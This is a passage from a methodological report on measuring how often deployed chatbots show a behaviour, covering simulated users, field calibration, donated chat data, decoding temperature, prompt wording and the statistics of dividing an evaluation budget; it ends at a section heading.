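This effect also differs from the gap between the two groups in real life. Suppose 80% of fluent users have degrees but only 30% of learners do. Fluent users get errors 10.4% of the time and learners 20.4%, a gap of 10 points. If both groups had the learners' mix of education, the gap would be 9 points, which is the part due to language. The difference in education accounts for the remaining point. A company can use the 10-point gap to decide whether learners get worse service, but it needs the four separate rates to find the cause.

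A factorial design, which tests every combination of the attributes, provides these rates. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of chatbot advice on eating disorders, takes real questions from a support forum and sends them either alone or with short biographies that vary the user's vulnerability to eating disorders, body mass index, gender and race. Because researchers set these attributes themselves, the measured differences between groups aren't shrunk by wrong guesses about who users are.

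Ten attributes with two values each already give 1,024 simulated users, and some combinations, such as a retired teenager, are implausible. An evaluator can instead test a random sample of the plausible combinations and weight the results by how common each one is in the target population. Twin controls for some of these users would provide the noise floor.

### Calibrating simulated users with a small field sample

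Simulated users become more useful when an evaluator compares them with real people on the behavior in question. This could take six steps.

1. Recruit a few hundred people from the target population. Have each person ask a few of the test questions twice with memory on and twice with it off.
2. With their permission, build a simulated counterpart of each person from the saved memories, custom instructions and plan on the account. A person with no saved memories gets a counterpart with none.
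3. Ask the counterparts the same questions the same number of times, in the same week and through the app if possible.
4. Compare the rate of the behavior, the differences between users, and the differences between repeated answers to one user. A simulator can match the total variety while getting the last two wrong.
5. Adjust the simulation using half of the people and questions, then check it on the other half.
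6. Run the adjusted simulation on a much larger set of users, and correct its result by the average error found in the people held back for checking.

The evaluator has to read the account's settings in step 2, because what the chatbot says about the information it has is unreliable. In the field study, 251 ChatGPT users said they had given the app their name, but ChatGPT told 39% of them that it didn't have their name. If the simulation also writes the user's messages, the evaluator should check those separately. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does this by sorting messages into clusters of similar behavior and comparing how common each cluster is among real and simulated users.

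Wang, Ho and Koyejo released their field data so that others could calibrate simulations. Because the data has one answer per person, researchers can use it to check a simulation's average rates and total variety, but they can't separate differences between users from chance.

The correction in step 6 removes the simulation's average error, but it may not make the estimate more precise. Suppose 9% of the 200 people held back for checking receive an answer that shows the behavior. Their simulated counterparts receive one 13% of the time, and a set of 5,000 simulated users receives one 12% of the time. The corrected estimate is $12+(9-13)=8\%$. Its precision depends on how well each simulated user matches the real person.

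| | Weak match | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| Only the real user's answer shows the behavior | 4% | 1% |
| Only the counterpart's answer shows it | 8% | 5% |
| Both show it | 5% | 8% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |

The 200 people alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.0 points. Adding 5,000 simulated users makes the estimate worse if the match is weak and only slightly better if it is close. Since the simulated users in *PRISM-X* predicted individuals poorly, evaluators should calculate whether a large simulation would improve on a small field study before assuming that it does.

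### Donated conversations and privacy

Building realistic counterparts requires people to share what a chatbot remembers about them. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked the 238 ChatGPT users with saved memories to share them, and offered a randomly chosen half an extra $0.40. Of those offered the extra payment, 44% agreed, compared with 21% of the others. The memories included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and information about friends and children who had not given consent. The researchers did not release the memories. They also withheld the full text of the recommendations because the chatbots often cited personal details to explain them.

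Researchers can also collect past conversations from users. Under European privacy law, people can request their data from OpenAI and then donate it. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the files include every message, when it was sent, and which model answered. These histories show the answers each person received, given their memory, subscription plan and choice of questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected in four countries to assess the health answers people had received. Like companies' own logs, donated histories are better for estimating how often a behavior occurs than for testing personalization.

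Few people donate their chat histories, and those who do differ from other users. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed a study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated chats from Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, with participants who did not. Donors were more likely to be single, to have used chatbots for a long time and to disclose a lot about themselves. People who used the app most intensely were less likely to donate, as were people with higher well-being. An evaluator studying emotional dependence through donated chats would therefore miss many of the heaviest users. The paper adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model relies on assumptions about conversations that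 nobody outside the company has seen.

A conversation history can still identify someone after names are removed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's software deleted names and contact details on each participant's own device before uploading anything. But people also describe their workplaces, relatives and major life events, and no automatic method reliably removes those details. The researchers therefore keep the conversations private and paraphrase the examples they publish. The companion study let participants redact sensitive passages themselves, which gives them more control but may remove the messages that a safety evaluator needs.

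Researchers could reduce the risk by running the grader on each participant's device and uploading only its verdicts. They would not see the conversations, but they also couldn't check the grader for mistakes. A few participants could agree to share some of the graded answers in full, although those participants might again differ from everyone else.

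## How much do wording and random decoding change the answer?

Two people with identical accounts can ask the same thing and get different answers because they phrase it differently or because the model's random draws differ. Many benchmarks remove both differences by using one wording and a temperature of zero. That makes results easier to compare, but it can badly distort estimates of how often users encounter a behavior.

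### What temperature does to a rate

At each step, a model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit. Decoding at temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T)\;=\;\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}\;=\;\frac{p_i^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ without the $(T)$ is the probability at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the tokens that were already likely.

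Suppose a model answers with a single token and, at a temperature of 1, picks a bad answer with probability 0.4 and a good one with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares both numbers, so the bad rate is $0.16/(0.16+0.36)$, or about 31%. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the good answer. An evaluator who tests at 0 would report a bad rate of 0%, although people who use the model at a temperature of 1 get the bad answer 40% of the time.

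| Bad rate at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 60% | 69% | 100% |

Errors in the last two rows may partly cancel over many prompts, but not when the behavior is rare. A rare behavior is usually unlikely on every prompt, so a low temperature can make it disappear from the results.

With longer answers, even the direction of the error is hard to predict, because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose bad answers all begin with the same word, which has probability 0.4, while good answers begin with either of two words with probability 0.3 each. The bad rate is 40% at a temperature of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 100% at zero. An evaluator therefore can't convert a rate measured at one temperature into the rate at another.

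Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, removes unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales them to add up to one, and draws from that set. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and $p$ is 0.9, the first three stay and the fourth can never appear. A harmful answer that begins with the fourth token would then never occur, though the model itself gives it a 5% chance. (A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.)

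### Matching the deployed settings

An evaluation of what users receive should use the decoding settings of the deployed product. With many recent models, evaluators can no longer choose other settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the API rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

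Google took a riskier approach with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore these settings without returning an error. An old test script that sets the temperature to zero will still run, and its author may report results as "temperature zero" when they came from the default temperature. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, requests for the retired Gemini 3.5 Flash now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A script written for the older model could therefore run on a different model with different decoding settings, even though its code hasn't changed.

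Even where a low temperature works, it may cause failures that users never see. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that temperatures below 1 can make Gemini 3 models repeat themselves or perform worse, especially on difficult math and reasoning problems.

If the deployed settings are unknown, the API's defaults are the best starting point, though the app may use others. Where the API still accepts a temperature, the evaluator can run some of the prompts at several plausible values. The unknown temperature matters little if the rate barely changes, but if the rate changes a lot, the evaluator should report the range or test a sample of prompts in the app.

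Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before answering, now needs the same care. Claude Opus 5 thinks by default, whereas Opus 4.8 did not. Google lowered the default effort from high to medium between Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two tests that used "default settings" may therefore have run models with different amounts of thinking.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

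In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero, which evaluators often choose so that others can repeat their results exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model, Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

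The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A model does a huge number of additions for each token. If its two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may change too.

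The order of addition changes mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size varies with traffic, and the software splits up its sums differently for different sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that parallel processes add numbers in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it because repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit either explanation, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware rather than repeating identical runs.

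The researchers ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and number of processors. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math exam had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

The 9.15-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because the exam has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. Rounding can therefore make individual answers unrepeatable while barely affecting a rate measured over many prompts.

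Engineers have since made exact repetition more practical:

- Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds.
- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. It also lets developers fix the random seed of each request, which makes answers repeatable above temperature zero.
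- *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed exact repetition to ten that did not cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. It suggests that this cost may be why such methods are mostly used for debugging.
- *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead, and produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant approach.

These modes do not always work as intended. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, in four configurations. Three of the four produced identical logits in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. Their own system produced identical logits in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A mismatch means only that some logit differed slightly, which may not change the text.

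Reproducing an answer exactly is useful for checking another team's work or finding a bug. It does not show whether the answer is typical, because repeating one random draw a thousand times provides no more information about the other answers users might get. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs, reported with error bars, where the budget allows.

### How much of the variation is chance?

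Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured random variation by asking 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 answers to each version, for a total of 12,000, using each provider's default settings. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer.

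They treated each result as a sum:

$$Y_{mpr}\;=\;\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+(\alpha\beta)_{mp}+\varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, $\beta_p$ is the effect of the prompt, $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ allows a prompt to work better with some models than others, and $\varepsilon_{mpr}$ is the remaining variation between repeated answers. Each term's variance component is its share of the total variance.

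| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular pairs of model and prompt | 12.07% | about 11% |
| Repeated answers to one prompt by one model | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Chance matters more to an evaluator who is studying a single chatbot, because there are no differences between models to account for. Differences among repeated answers to the same prompt make up about 18% of the remaining variation in originality and 69% in the number of ideas. An evaluator who drew one answer per prompt could easily mistake some of this variation for an effect of the prompt.

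These shares may not apply to other tasks. A request for creative ideas has many acceptable answers, whereas a factual question may have only one. The originality score also averages about 48 ideas per answer, which reduces much of the randomness that would remain in a single yes-or-no grade. The researchers acknowledge that repeated answers may also differ because of server load or unannounced updates.

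How much random decoding matters also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its answers. If every prompt has the same 2% chance of failure, all the variation comes from random decoding. If the model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others, all the variation comes from differences between prompts. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it alone to decide how to split a budget between new prompts and repeated answers (a later section works this out).

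### Wording as a sample

Users ask the same question in many ways, and an evaluator who writes it down once has sampled just one of them. If $P(w\mid q)$ is the share of people with question $q$ who would use wording $w$, and $p(q,w)$ is the rate of the behavior for that wording, the rate for the question is

$$p_q\;=\;\sum_w P(w\mid q)\,p(q,w).$$

Consider three ways to ask about ibuprofen, with invented rates of a harmful answer.

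| Wording | Share of users | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen every day? | 70% | 2% |
| ibuprofen daily ok?? | 20% | 5% |
| advil every day safe or no | 10% | 20% |

Users encounter the behavior 4.4% of the time. Testing only the tidy wording gives 2%, averaging the three wordings equally gives 9%, and testing only the worst wording gives 20%.

Two papers from 2024 increased concern about wording. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting, such as spacing and separators, could change one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the scores and rankings of 20 models changed. They called for testing models with many prompts instead of one.

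More recent results are mixed. In the plastic bottle study, which included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewording the prompt, reordering it or adding typing errors left originality about the same as the baseline. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests skill at finding security weaknesses, rewrote each prompt once for three models. This changed some scores but not the main conclusions. By contrast, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the template around a question affects a model's logits more than the question itself does.

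Models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models on an index of how much small changes to a template alter the model's internal use of the words. The index ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. It doesn't translate directly into a share of changed answers, but a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

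Headline figures for sensitivity to wording also need to be compared with a noise floor, as in the search audits. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences of up to 45% between equivalent prompts. Such figures measure the gap between the highest and lowest results, and chance alone produces a gap. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. With ten wordings and one random answer per question, the best and worst scores would differ by about 14 points on average. Running a single wording ten times would show how much of an observed gap is noise.

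Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this problem, and it can make wording look more important than it is. If a new wording lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 51% to 49%, users at a temperature of 1 would hardly notice, but at a temperature of zero the answer would flip.

The wording of the grader's instructions can also vary. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorts the differences between judging prompts into six kinds, one of which is whether the prompt calls the model an expert evaluator or tells it to act as a judge. Evaluators can check whether wording affects their results by regrading a sample of answers with reworded instructions.

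### The same question, or a different one?

A different answer to a reworded prompt shows instability only if the question is still the same. "Is it OK to take ibuprofen daily?" and "Can I take ibuprofen every day?" should get the same medical advice. "Can I take ibuprofen every day with kidney disease?" should get different advice, and "Why is daily ibuprofen dangerous?" asks only about the risks. Two versions can be treated as the same question if a knowledgeable person would give both the same answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* similarly counts only changes that preserve the meaning and excludes those that change the instructions.

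The plastic bottle study mixed the two kinds. Its prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality largely because some of them asked for more originality, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. This is evidence that models follow instructions, so the 36% does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase.

Small changes in wording can also alter the task by accident. One prompt variant in that study, meant to be minor, told the models not to use titles or colons. The models complied almost perfectly, but they produced fewer ideas and repeated one another more because the ban disrupted their usual format.

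An estimate of what users receive should include both kinds of variation, because real users ask all of these questions. An evaluator should separate them only when measuring how stable the model is.

Invented paraphrases are a weak substitute for users' own words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks with hundreds of thousands of prompt variations, grouped by type of linguistic change. A study like this can show which changes affect the models' answers, but not how often people make them. Models asked for paraphrases also tend to write complete, correctly spelled sentences, while a worried person may type three words or include a family history.

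Evaluators can find real wordings by grouping messages in a chat log in which users ask the same thing. For questions that rarely appear in a log, they can describe a situation to several dozen people and have each write the message they would send. The description should avoid the obvious phrases, or people will copy them. The number of people who use each wording gives it a rough weight.

### Opinions created by the answer format

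Many tests of political or moral views require the model to choose A or B and write nothing else. Users rarely impose that rule, and it can make a slight tendency look like an opinion.

Suppose that when a chatbot answers freely, it takes no side on a policy 90% of the time, supports it 6% of the time and opposes it 4% of the time. A forced format that only lets it support or oppose the policy removes its most common response. If the other two responses keep their relative sizes, the chatbot now supports the policy in 60% of answers. At a temperature of zero, if the choice is a single token, it supports the policy every time. The evaluator might conclude that the chatbot firmly supports the policy, even though it does so in only 6% of its free answers.

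*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examined a popular multiple-choice test of political views. Models gave different answers when they did not have to choose one of the options, and their forced answers also depended on how the prompt forced them to choose.

The order of the options can also make a model appear to have an opinion. If a model picks the first option 70% of the time regardless of its content, a policy will appear to have 70% support when listed first and 30% when listed second. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which removes the bias but still looks like a divided opinion when the model has none. Reversing the question is another check. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) does this with factual questions, asking models which of two things is smaller as well as which is larger, and notes that even minor rephrasing can flip a choice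 between two options.

The better test for ordinary use lets the model answer freely and gives the grader categories for taking no side, presenting several views and refusing. Some users ask for a one-word answer, and the sample should include these requests in proportion to how often they occur.

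## How should a fixed budget be divided among prompts, users and repeated answers?

An evaluator with a budget to collect and grade 3,000 answers could ask 100 questions 30 times each from one user's account, or have 3,000 users ask one question each. If the evaluator picks the users and questions at random, both designs give an unbiased estimate of how often users encounter a behavior, but the margin of error can be more than ten times larger with the single account.

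*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a common starting point for calculating margins of error, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population. The variance of the score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from random variation in the answers to each question. For an estimate of what users receive, the variance has two more parts, one from differences between users and one because a prompt may cause trouble for some users but not others.

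### Where the error comes from

Let $Y_{upr}$ be 1 if the $r$-th answer to prompt $p$ from user $u$'s account shows the behavior, and 0 if not. It can be written as a sum:

$$Y_{upr}\;=\;\theta+a_u+b_p+c_{up}+e_{upr}$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall rate, $a_u$ is the difference between the user's rate and $\theta$, and $b_p$ is the difference between the prompt's rate and $\theta$. The interaction $c_{up}$ covers cases such as a question about painkillers that is risky only for an account whose memory mentions kidney disease. The term $e_{upr}$ is the chance variation when the same account repeats the same prompt.

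Each of these terms has a variance component, written $\sigma_u^2$, $\sigma_p^2$, $\sigma_{up}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If $U$ users each ask the same $P$ prompts $R$ times, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\;=\;\frac{\sigma_u^2}{U}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{up}^2}{UP}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{UPR}.$$

A user's $a_u$ is the same in all of that user's answers, so it averages out only over more users, just as $b_p$ averages out only over more prompts. Repeated answers reduce only the last term.

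Suppose the variance components are 0.010 for users, 0.040 for prompts, 0.020 for their interaction and 0.130 for random draws. They add up to 0.200, the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict with a rate of about 28%. The table shows how much each source adds to the variance of the estimated rate, in squared percentage points, for three ways of collecting 3,000 answers.

| Design | Users | Prompts | Interaction | Draws | Standard error |
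|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 100 prompts, 30 repeats | 100 | 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 10.3 points |
| 30 users, the same 100 prompts, no repeats | 3.33 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 2.8 points |
| 3,000 users, one different prompt each | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.8 points |

Random draws have the largest variance component, but they add the same small amount of error to every design because each design has 3,000 of them. Nearly all the error in the one-user design comes from the choice of user. Its standard error would still be 10 points with infinitely many prompts and repeats.

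An evaluator who treated the 3,000 answers from one user as independent would report a standard error of 0.8 points, about a thirteenth of the true figure. The evaluator couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because answers from one user don't show how much users differ.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in tests of AI agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Each of the nine benchmarks in the paper's main dataset used only two or three scaffolds. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, because much of the remaining uncertainty came from the scaffolds.

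### What one answer per user cannot show

The design with 3,000 users gives the most precise overall rate. But it collects only one answer per person, as the field study of ChatGPT and Gemini users did, so the evaluator can't separate differences between users from random variation in the answers. The evaluator also can't tell which prompts are risky or estimate the variance components needed to plan the next study.

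A few repeats solve part of this problem with little loss of precision. If 2,500 users take part and 500 of them ask their question twice, there are still 3,000 answers, and the standard error rises only from 0.82 to about 0.86 points. With the components above, about 26% of the repeated pairs would disagree, compared with 40% of pairs from different users and prompts, so the evaluator could estimate the share of variation due to chance. Separating the effects of users and prompts would also require some people to ask a second, different question.

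Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used this idea to narrow margins of error. They considered running 880 coding tasks five times each, with a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 answers. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the repeated answers mostly agree, the missing answers probably would too, so the method can report a narrower margin of error. In 15 of 16 tests, its margins were narrower on average than those from 1,100 answers drawn at random from the full plan, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

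### Crossed designs, nested designs and clustered errors

In a crossed design, 30 users all get the same 100 prompts, while in a nested design each user gets 100 different ones. The nested design estimates the overall rate more precisely, with a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 2.8, because it covers 3,000 prompts instead of 100. The crossed design is better for comparing users, because in a nested design a user with a high rate may simply have had riskier prompts.

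In both designs, answers from the same user tend to resemble each other. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\;=\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2$$

If the answers in cluster $c$ all err in the same direction, their deviations add up instead of canceling. For equal clusters of $m$ answers, with correlation $\rho$ between answers in the same cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$. In the nested example, $\rho$ is $0.010/0.200=0.05$, so 100 answers per user multiply the variance by 5.95. A correlation this small can therefore make 3,000 answers only about as informative as 500 independent ones.

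Miller measured how much clustering changes the standard error on two reading benchmarks and a math benchmark. DROP has many questions about each passage, and clustering by passage made its standard error 3.05 times as large. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which contains each math problem in several languages, and by a factor of 1.10 on RACE-H.

A crossed design has two kinds of cluster, users and prompts, and correcting for only one understates the standard error. With 30 users and 100 prompts, clustering by user gives a standard error of 2.0 points and clustering by prompt gives 2.1. Two-way clustering adds the two variances and subtracts the part counted twice, which gives the correct standard error of 2.8 points.

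### When users or prompts cost more than answers

So far every answer has had the same price. In a field study, however, recruiting someone may cost far more than having that person ask another question. Let $c_u$ be the cost of recruiting a user and $c_a$ the cost of collecting and grading an answer. If each answer uses a new prompt, the best number of answers per user is

$$m^*\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{c_u}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_{up}^2+\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_u^2}}.$$

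With $5 per user, $0.20 per answer and the components above, this comes to about 22. The table shows what a budget of $3,000 would buy.

| Answers per user | Users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 1.86 points |
| 13 | 394 | 0.79 points |
| 22 | 319 | 0.76 points |
| 100 | 120 | 1.00 points |

The exact number of questions per participant hardly matters near the optimum. Asking 13 would be almost as good as asking 22, and 13 was the most that Wang, Ho and Koyejo could ask before pilot participants began dropping out. But all participants in that study answered the same 13 questions. In this example, giving everyone the same questions would raise the standard error from 0.79 to 5.6 points if the estimate is meant to cover other questions too.

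The same reasoning applies to prompts and repeats. For a single account, the mean of $T$ answers, with $R$ repeats per prompt, has variance $(R\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2)/T$, where $\sigma_p^2$ includes the interaction. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of this form and concludes that one answer per prompt is best if a new prompt uses no more of the budget than a repeated answer.

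How much precision you lose by repeating prompts depends on how much the model's failure rate varies between them. In the earlier example, a model misbehaves in 2% of its answers. With a budget of 1,000 answers, if every prompt has the same chance of failure, 100 prompts with ten answers each give the same standard error as 1,000 prompts with one answer each, 0.44 percentage points. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the repeats add nothing, and the standard error with 100 prompts is 1.4 points.

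Repeated answers become worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because a doctor has to write and check each one. If a new prompt costs 20 times as much as an answer, and the variance components are 0.040 for prompts and 0.130 for draws, the best number of answers per prompt is $\sqrt{20\times0.130/0.040}$, or about 8.

Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeated answers, because it can increase the variance between questions. In Miller's example, the model answers each question with a single true-or-false token, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random variation in answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question stays at 1/4, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

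### These questions, or questions like them?

Whether the margin of error should include the prompt component depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set.

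With 30 users and 100 prompts, the standard error is 2.8 points if the prompts are a sample from a larger population and 2.0 points if they are the whole target. So two models can differ significantly on a benchmark even when there isn't strong evidence that they differ on similar questions. Researchers in other fields have also confused these two targets. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many rely on equally small sets of pictures or words.

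Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. Such a model can express the log-odds of a behavior as an average plus random effects:

$$\ln\frac{p_{up}}{1-p_{up}}\;=\;\mu+a_u+b_p+c_{up}$$

Using log-odds keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1, whereas a simple sum can fall outside that range. The model estimates the spread of each effect from all the data at once, and it can handle designs with missing combinations. However, its variance components are on the log-odds scale, so an evaluator can't put them directly into the variance formula above. The evaluator can instead use the fitted model to simulate proposed designs and see how much the estimated rate varies.

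Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the statistical model's assumptions held, it gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, also shows why benchmarks with equal scores can need different designs. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems. They answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. The table problems would therefore benefit more than the logic problems from new questions, and less from repeated answers.

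If the evaluator wants results for only the questions being tested and uses one fixed account, only repeated answers can reduce the error. The best plan, called Neyman allocation, gives each question a number of repeats proportional to the standard deviation of its answers, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer shows the behavior. A question with a 50% probability should get about 3.6 times as many repeats as one with a 2% probability.

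An evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from a few trial answers per question. Compared with repeating every question equally, this method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with a budget of 8 answers per question and 33.6% with 64. Knowing the rates exactly would have reduced it by about 60%. When the budget is small, the trial answers leave too little of it to make full use of the estimates.

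### Paired comparisons and power

Comparing two models takes less data if both answer the same prompts, because a difficult prompt usually lowers both scores and partly cancels out. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt from each model, the variance of the difference between models A and B is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\Big),\qquad \omega^2=\mathrm{Var}(x_A)+\mathrm{Var}(x_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B).$$

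Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the models' rates on a prompt, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of their random draws. If the same prompts are difficult for both models, the covariance is large and $\omega^2$ is small.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) calls the first part of this variance data noise and the second part prediction noise. Wang measured both for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. The table shows the effect on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, for models that score around 50%.

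| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

These results favor repeated answers, unlike the rule of one answer per prompt, because HumanEval has only 164 questions and an evaluator can't add more. Suppose instead that an evaluator can draw new prompts from a log to compare two versions of a chatbot. Both versions have components of 0.040 for prompts and 0.130 for draws, and their rates have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts.

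| Answers from each version | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one answer each | 1.84 points | 1.64 points |
| 1,000 prompts, ten answers each | 1.03 points | 0.58 points |
| 10,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.58 points | 0.52 points |

New prompts are still better than repeats, but pairing makes the gap so small that repeats would be better if each new prompt cost even slightly more than another answer. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers. For behaviors such as flattery, the balance between noise from the choice of prompts and noise from repeated answers may be different.

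Before collecting any data, the evaluator should check the study's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a paired comparison needs about

$$n\;=\;\frac{7.85\,\big(\omega^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two chatbot versions would take about 2,300 prompts with one answer each or 300 prompts with ten. Miller gives an example without random draws that needs 969 questions. It uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, but Miller's stated assumptions (evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

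### The grader's share of the error

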